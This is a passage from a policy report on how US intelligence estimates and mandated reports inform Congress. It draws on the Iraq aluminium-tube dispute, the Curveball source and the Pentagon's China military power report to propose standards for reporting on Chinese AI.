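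British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied working on weapons, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for medical research. Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States the next year. In 1998 he told Congress that more than 60,000 people had worked in the Soviet programme and that it had stockpiled hundreds of tonnes of anthrax. Other researchers dispute some of his claims about particular weapons, but Yeltsin's admissions and later visits support his broader claim that the programme was vast.

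Ten years after Pasechnik's defection, American agencies relied on another human source about biological weapons. An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making such weapons in mobile laboratories, a story he had made up. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed on almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Largely because of him, the agencies went from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying with high confidence that it did.

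The WMD Commission's 2005 *Case Study* explains that the foreign intelligence service would not give the Americans direct access to Curveball. CIA analysts trusted his stories too readily because they matched what the analysts already believed. British questioners could test Pasechnik's account face to face, and experts could later visit institutes he had described. A single informant inside a Chinese AI laboratory could be as valuable as Pasechnik or as misleading as Curveball, so analysts reporting to Congress should state when a judgment depends on one person.

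### An estimate in three weeks

In September 2002 Congress was about to vote on war with Iraq, but US intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Senator Richard Durbin, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for one on 9 September. Three other members, Bob Graham, Dianne Feinstein and Carl Levin, made the same request within eight days.

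The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives a timeline of the estimate. The officer in charge had his instructions by 12 September, circulated a draft on the 23rd and held one all-day meeting of analysts on the 25th. The agencies' senior representatives approved the estimate on 1 October. The officials who manage such estimates told the committee that they would ideally have about three months to produce one.

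To save time, the estimate's drafters took text from existing papers and skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council said outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". But the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors knew Iraq's factories, had already questioned the estimate's most important nuclear evidence, the aluminium tubes.

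### What were the tubes for?

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. Each was to be 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. United Nations rules barred Iraq from importing them because such tubes could be used to enrich uranium. Authorities abroad seized a shipment of about 2,000, which let analysts examine some of them.

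A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a tube called a rotor. The heavier atoms tend to move outwards, leaving the gas near the centre richer in the kind of uranium a bomb needs. On 10 April 2001 the CIA reported that the tubes were probably rotors and had little other use, though it admitted that aluminium rotors would be less advanced than the steel machines Iraq had been ready to build before the 1991 Gulf War.

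The Department of Energy, whose laboratories have the government's main experts on centrifuges, disagreed the next day. It thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets or another conventional weapon, but had not yet found one that matched. By 9 May it had matched them to Iraq's 81-millimetre artillery rocket. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it had 66,737 tubes for these rockets, made of the same alloy and with the same dimensions.

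The two sides interpreted almost every feature differently:

| Evidence | Case for centrifuges (CIA) | Case for rockets (Energy Department) |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Needlessly expensive for rockets | Iraq had used it in rockets before |
| Size | Similar to two old centrifuge designs | Half the diameter of Iraq's 1990 centrifuge, with walls over three times too thick |
| Precision | Far greater than a rocket needs | Inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when copying a design |
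| Price, up to $17.50 each | So high that the project must be important | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |
| Pressure tests | Stress similar to that on a spinning rotor | A normal test for rocket casings; rotors need spin tests |
| Buying methods | Shipment through other countries to hide the user | Open haggling with many suppliers, as in ordinary military purchases |

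*Iraq*, a Department of Energy technical note from September 2002, adds that the order specified a protective coating on the outside of the tubes. Missile makers commonly use such a coating to stop parts from damaging each other at launch, but it would probably cause problems in a centrifuge.

The quantity was also odd. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size to make one bomb a year, but it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run that many centrifuges.

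The CIA could have checked the rocket explanation more thoroughly. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, which uses the same kind of tube. A CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's exact specifications, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

It also relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which thought it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were meant for rockets. The centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in a report a year earlier. The analysts later said they had never received the report.

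After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found no evidence of a centrifuge programme after 1991. It concluded that the best explanation for the tubes was that Iraq wanted them for rockets. Iraqi engineers had asked for high precision partly because the rockets were inaccurate and partly because the engineers feared blame from a demanding boss. However, Iraq had accepted less precise, locally made tubes for the same rockets just before the war, which didn't fit this explanation neatly.

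### Four agencies against two

At the meeting on 25 September, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the satellite-imagery agency judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The estimate therefore said that "most agencies" saw the tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. But the Senate Intelligence Committee notes that two of the four agencies in the majority mainly collect intelligence and don't weigh all the evidence. The agencies that do weigh it split two to two, with the government's centrifuge experts among the dissenters.

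The Energy Department weakened its dissent by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, even though it rejected the tubes as evidence. It relied instead on other purchases, the movements of nuclear scientists and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The WMD Commission found this evidence very thin, and the main documents about uranium from Niger turned out to be crude forgeries. An Energy Department analyst admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

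Only the State Department's intelligence bureau drew the conclusion that the technical evidence supported. It accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and said that, without them, there was no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear programme.

The Energy Department could at least record its dissent, because its intelligence office belongs to the intelligence community. CAISI is outside that community, so it would have no such right in the proposed NIE on Chinese AI. Congress could require the estimate to include CAISI's view of how well Chinese models perform, even where the agencies disagree.

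### How the doubts faded in public

The classified estimate did record the dispute. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces its main findings, which the White House released in July 2003. The Energy Department's disagreement appears in brackets directly after the majority's view, and the State Department's fills two paragraphs at the end. A long annex set out the technical arguments.

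The public version came out on 4 October 2002, a week before Congress finished voting to authorise the war. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) mentions that "some believe" the tubes were for conventional weapons, but does not say that these included the centrifuge experts. The summary dropped other doubts too:

| Subject | Classified summary | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
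| Nuclear programme | State Department sees no compelling case for a full programme | Dissent missing |
| Chemical weapons | Warns of "little specific information" about the stockpile | Gives an estimate without the warning |
| Biological weapons | "We judge" that Iraq has some | States it as a fact and adds a possible attack on the United States |
| Drones | Air Force doubts they are mainly for chemical or biological weapons | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological weapons; dissent missing |

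No official seems to have ordered the drafters to exaggerate. Officials had begun the public paper in May, at the White House's request, before anyone knew which agency's name would be on it. A manager therefore told its author to avoid "we", which also removed phrases such as "we judge". The National Intelligence Council kept disagreements between agencies out of public papers, in case they gave a foreign country a believable cover story.

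That was a poor reason to hide the disagreement about the tubes, because Iraq had given inspectors the rocket explanation six years earlier. An agency with a real secret to protect can leave out the reasons for a dissent and still say which agency disagrees. A law requiring a public summary should require it to at least name the dissenting agencies and give the confidence level of each judgment.

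Members of Congress could read the classified version, but few did. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past its five-page summary. The President had less excuse for missing the dispute. According to the National Journal (2006), his one-page summary recorded both dissents on the tubes. The New York Times found that the White House had heard of the Energy Department's doubts almost a year before officials began using the tubes to argue for war.

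Outside experts could not check the estimate even after the invasion. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that requests secret documents, asked for a copy and received 93 pages, only 14 of which contained any text.

### What the investigations found

In July 2004 the Senate committee concluded that most of the estimate's main judgments overstated the intelligence or were not supported by it. The commission, co-chaired by federal judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, reported to President Bush in March 2005. It found that the agencies had been wrong about nearly everything except Iraq's missiles, which did exceed the permitted range.

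The commission blamed the nuclear error mainly on poor analysis. Before the 1991 war the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear and biological programmes, and analysts were determined not to be fooled again, so they began to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the Army's analysts called this "a poorly disguised cover story". But Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement was hardly evidence either way.

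Neither investigation found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, which is a separate question from how politicians used them. In 2008 Senator Jay Rockefeller, by then the Senate committee's chairman, said the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated or contradicted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*.

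The deadline caused some mistakes. One State Department analyst disagreed with the judgment on drones but never joined the Air Force's dissent, and blamed the speed of the process. The dissent on African uranium by the department's intelligence bureau was accidentally placed in the annex on tubes. Even so, the Senate committee did not think more time would have corrected the fundamental errors. That seems right about the tubes, because the CIA and the Energy Department had already been arguing about them for 17 months. George Tenet, the CIA's director, testified that he had not known about the argument until mid-September 2002.

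A longer deadline helps only if someone uses the time to settle disputes. Congress could order an estimate well before it has to vote and require the agencies, early on, to list any technical disagreement that a test or a document might resolve.

### The new analytic standards

In December 2004 Congress passed a law that created a Director of National Intelligence and required the director to have someone check whether analysis was objective, used all the available sources and considered alternatives. In 2007 the director issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which holds all the agencies to standards similar to those in the Senate's 2027 intelligence bill. Among other things, analysts must describe how reliable their sources are and say when a judgment has changed. A 2015 revision gave words of probability fixed ranges. For example, "likely" means a 55–80% chance.

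The National Intelligence Council changed how it writes estimates too. Agencies now have to assess the credibility of their own sources before the Council uses them in an estimate, a rule that might have kept Curveball's claims out. The Council also began to explain what the confidence levels in its estimates mean.

These standards would have helped in 2002, but perhaps less than it seems. The Iraq estimate already included dissents and confidence levels, and it gave its nuclear forecast only "moderate confidence". A writing standard also can't make an analyst ask for the specifications of an Italian rocket. Even if Congress wrote the standards into law, someone would still have to check the technical work.

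Readers can also easily mistake agreement about capability for evidence of intent. This weakness is harder to fix with a general standard, because inferring intent from capability would have been right about the Stepnogorsk factory but wrong about the tubes. All the agencies agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges. The CIA emphasised this agreement to policymakers, while noting that the agencies disagreed about the tubes' purpose, and the public paper also put the agreement first.

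Chinese AI poses the same problem, since a data centre that could train a model for cyberattacks could also run a shopping assistant. Analysts reporting to Congress should therefore describe what a system or site can do separately from any evidence about its owner's plans.

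## The Pentagon's annual report on China's military

Since 2000 the Pentagon has had to send Congress a yearly report on China's military, usually called the China military power report. The reports have given Congress and the public a great deal of information that they could not easily have found elsewhere. But the newest edition came almost eleven months late, and outsiders can't check its most quoted figure, the number of Chinese nuclear warheads.

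### From seven topics to fourteen

*Selected Military Capabilities of the People's Republic of China* (1997) preceded the annual series and responded to an earlier order from Congress that set seven topics. Section 1202 of the defence act for fiscal year 2000 then required a report every year. According to the first edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Military Power of People's Republic of China* (2000), the report had to cover China's strategy and the "probable future course of military-technological development".

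That edition had 23 pages, according to *Make the Pentagon's China Report Really Matter* (Estep, 2025). Congress amended the list of contents in 2009, 2011, 2014 and 2016, and by 2023 the report had grown to 212 pages. The version of section 1202 printed with the U.S. Code's *§ 113. Secretary of Defense* has 14 items, including China's maritime militia, its influence operations against American alliances, and what each side hopes to gain from contacts between the two armed forces. The last item covers any other development the Secretary considers relevant to American security, so the Pentagon could add a chapter on frontier AI without a new law.

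Estep worked on the Pentagon's Indo-Pacific policy team, which helps produce the annual report. The Heritage Foundation's *Sounding the Warning* describes the annual report's contents as the official views of both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Unlike a National Intelligence Estimate, the annual report doesn't have to show where agencies disagree.

The law requires an unclassified report with an optional classified annex. TribLive reports that, in practice, Congress gets a classified version and the public an unclassified summary. The report goes to the armed services, foreign affairs and intelligence committees of both chambers. This list is sensible for a military report but leaves out the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls.

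### Six editions of one number

The warhead count is the best test of the report because the Pentagon has published a current figure and a forecast in most of the report's recent editions. The table compares them with the next estimate from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that relies on public sources.

| Edition | Published | Pentagon's count | Pentagon's forecast | Federation's estimate |
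|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | September 2020 | Low 200s | Doubling within ten years | 350 (December 2020) |
| 2021 | November 2021 | – | 700 by 2027, 1,000 by 2030 | 350 (November 2021) |
| 2022 | November 2022 | Over 400 | 1,500 by 2035 | 410 (March 2023) |
| 2023 | October 2023 | Over 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | 500 (January 2024) |
| 2024 | December 2024 | Over 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | 600 (March 2025) |
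| 2025 | December 2025 | Low 600s | Over 1,000 by 2030 | 620 (July 2026) |

In 2020, the Pentagon forecast that China would have a little over 400 warheads by about 2030, but two years later it reported that China had already passed that number. To its credit, it printed the old forecast next to the new one in the 2025 edition, so readers could see the error.

New evidence probably explains much of the revision. In 2021, outside researchers revealed three fields of missile silos in China with room for up to 320 missiles (Korda 2026, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). But the Pentagon doesn't publish the method behind its forecasts, so outsiders can't tell how much each silo added to them.

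American forecasts have also been too high. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the Federation's latest estimate, describes a 1984 study in which the Defense Intelligence Agency forecast more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the Pentagon's count for that year. General Anthony Cotton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". China had outpaced the 2020 forecast, but not those of 1984 and 1999.

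### Did production slow down?

The Pentagon reported in the 2025 edition that China's stock of nuclear warheads had stayed in the low 600s through 2024, "reflecting a slower rate of production". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) compared this with an increase of about 100 warheads a year since 2020.

The evidence for a slowdown is weak. The previous edition's figure of more than 600 was for mid-2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report*, so the two counts are only about six months apart. At 100 warheads a year, China would have added about 50 in that time, and "more than 600" and "low 600s" are too vague to show whether it did. The December 2025 edition also gave Congress no count for 2025.

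The Pentagon still says China is on track to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. China had about 620 at the end of 2024, so it would have to add roughly 65 to 75 a year. That is below its earlier pace, so the forecast can stay the same despite a modest slowdown. The published text gives no production rate, so readers have to work this out themselves.

Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, rejects the slowdown altogether. Schneider, a former Pentagon official, points out that the same edition describes China loading missiles into more than 100 new silos, while the Federation counted only about 30 loaded silos in early 2025, and that those missiles need warheads. This is a fair puzzle, but the two counts come from different organisations, so the difference between them may not reflect growth. Schneider's explanation is Chinese disinformation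 or "deep state" analysis, but the article has no direct evidence for either.

From public information, Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation can reach a total of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos. They haven't found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm that China has loaded 100 silos. Korda thinks the Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted communications.

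The last column of the table is therefore not independent confirmation. In 2020 the two counts differed widely, partly because the Pentagon counted only operational warheads while the Federation included some made for missiles not yet in service. Since then the Federation's figures, including those in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*, have been close to the Pentagon's and published within months of them. Kristensen and colleagues themselves warn that official and unofficial reports build on each other's estimates, sometimes without readers knowing, and can create an echo chamber.

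China's supply of weapons material provides a better check on the Pentagon's forecasts. Warheads need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and in 2023 an international panel of experts estimated that China had about 2.9 tonnes of separated plutonium and 14 tonnes of enriched uranium for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that this could support about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, but that adding more than 1,000 by 2035 would require new production. The Pentagon's forecast for 2030 is consistent with this estimate. Its forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035 depends more on what China does with two new reactors, which Beijing describes as civilian.

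The Pentagon published that 2035 forecast in 2022 and has not repeated it, so readers cannot tell whether it has withdrawn the figure or just had nothing to add. Schneider calls the failure to update it "inexplicable". The department could settle such questions with one sentence in each edition listing the forecasts it no longer holds.

Even a perfect count of warheads would not show why China is building more of them. American officials have described the build-up as an attempt to match the United States, though 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) uses the Pentagon's forecast but argues from Chinese sources that, since the 1960s, the size of the force has followed leaders' views of who their main adversary is.

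### What the report says about AI

The newest edition, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), discusses AI as part of how the Chinese army plans to fight. The army's main concept for a war with the United States, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, is to connect its sensors and command systems in one network, use AI to sort the data quickly, and direct its forces at weak points in the American military. The Pentagon also judges that the army is "almost certainly" working to add AI to its war games, in which specialised units imitate American forces.

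A goal stated in military doctrine is only weak evidence of a working system. The Pentagon notes that the Chinese army has not fought for decades and that its leaders worry about readiness.

The larger problem is timing. Erickson (2026) notes in *Latest Pentagon Report* that many facts in the December 2025 edition are current only to late 2024 or early 2025. A delay of about a year matters little for tracking an aircraft carrier that takes ten years to build, but it is far too long for tracking AI models.

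### Who uses the report

According to Estep, Congress, foreign governments and outside experts treat the report as the most authoritative public account of China's military. Researchers also depend on it. Korda used the 2025 edition to match several Chinese missile names with American ones. In the same edition, Erickson, a professor at the Naval War College, found a projection that China aims to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, which had not appeared anywhere else.

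Members of Congress have shown that they want the report. The Washington Times (2010) reported that in July 2010, when that year's edition was nearly five months overdue, senators from both parties complained that they had needed it for the debate on the defence bills. Five of them wrote to the Secretary of Defense.

It is harder to show that the report has changed a budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The Chinese Military* (2016) says only that money for particular American programmes "might" be tied to assessments of China's forces. Schneider complains that the United States has not increased its deployed nuclear weapons despite years of alarming warhead figures. The report may still affect spending by shaping what members of Congress take for granted, but that influence would be hard to detect in any single vote.

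The Heritage Foundation's *Changing America's China Policy* (2002) repeats a Washington joke that the longer a government report is, the less influence it has, especially if Congress ordered it. The commentary expected, probably rightly, that the 2002 China reports would be an exception because they put widespread worries about China on the official record.

The Chinese government protests against every edition. Its officials have called the Pentagon's claims "exaggerated" and "false narratives". According to Kristensen and colleagues, they have barely acknowledged the three silo fields but have not denied building them. Protests that offer no numbers give analysts little reason to change their estimates. The Commerce Department should expect the same reaction to a yearly report on Chinese AI.

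### Late, and softer in tone

The 2010 edition was due on 1 March but came out in mid-August. Congress later moved the deadline to 31 January, but the Pentagon published the last six editions between September and December. Erickson calls the 2025 edition, published on 23 December, a record for lateness. There was no edition in 2001, so the 2025 edition was only the 25th in 26 years.

Estep blames much of the delay on the report's length and proposes that the Pentagon publish it with the defence budget each spring and add shorter updates through the year. Members of Congress could then compare the threat with the spending meant to meet it. In recent years, the two documents have often come out more than six months apart.

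The Pentagon has dealt with the length differently, by concentrating on new information. The 2025 edition has 100 pages, down from 182 the year before. This addresses an old complaint in Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s China report becomes more pastel*, which said that an earlier edition had cost $97,000 and contained little news. But the shorter version doesn't mention China's missile submarines, and Korda warns that analysts now have to read several years' editions together. A short text of news with a complete table of current estimates at the back would serve both readers who want only the news and analysts who need the full picture.

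The Pentagon's warhead figures give only limited support to the suspicion that it exaggerates China's strength to justify a larger defence budget. Its 2020 forecast was much too low, and it reports slower growth in the newest edition.

Presidents' diplomacy seems to affect the report's tone more clearly. The 2010 edition dropped the words "military power" from its title, and officials told The Washington Times that this reflected the Obama administration's conciliatory approach, although Congress had changed the name in the previous year's defence act. In the preface to the 2025 edition, the Pentagon writes that relations with China are stronger than they have been in many years and that it does not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". The edition still includes the forecast of over 1,000 warheads, which is reassuring. This is one reason to require fixed figures, since officials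 can't soften them as easily as a preface.

### How such reports end

Congress allowed a similar series of reports to end. Section 721 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 1997 ordered the director of central intelligence to report every six months on how foreign countries were acquiring technology for weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. The public versions covered each country separately, including buyers such as Iran and North Korea and suppliers such as Russia and China. They often repeated earlier wording and gave few quantities, so readers could rarely tell whether a programme had sped up.

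Congress later reduced the frequency to once a year, then repealed the requirement through the intelligence act for 2013. It was removing recurring reports that burdened the agencies or that briefings could replace. Members of the intelligence committees may have benefited, since briefings are faster, but everyone else lost a public record that they could compare from year to year. The China military power report was probably better protected because it was widely read and contained figures that newspapers could quote.

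Nobody knows what share of mandated reports arrive late or go unread, because Congress has no complete inventory of them. Congress has tried to limit the reporting burden with sunset clauses, which end a requirement on a set date unless Congress renews it. A 1995 law ended most recurring reports on an official list after about four years, and Congress had to pass exemptions for the ones it wanted to keep. A 2016 law ended a group of defence reports after 2021, including one on landmines that dated from a treaty dispute in 1997.

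A clause for a single report works better because someone has to defend that report by name. In 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed renewing the Pentagon's report on Russia's military. A House provision summarised by FDD Action would have renewed the Pentagon's report on Iran and expanded it to cover Iran's cooperation with Russia, China and North Korea.

The China report has such a clause too, with an end date of 31 January 2027. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), from Representative Finstad of Minnesota, would have moved the date to 2030 and required more material on economic warfare, invasion and blockade. The U.S. Senate's *China Military Power Transparency Act of 2025* (2025) proposed the same extension. Unless Congress has enacted an extension or does so soon, the edition due in January will be the last the law requires.
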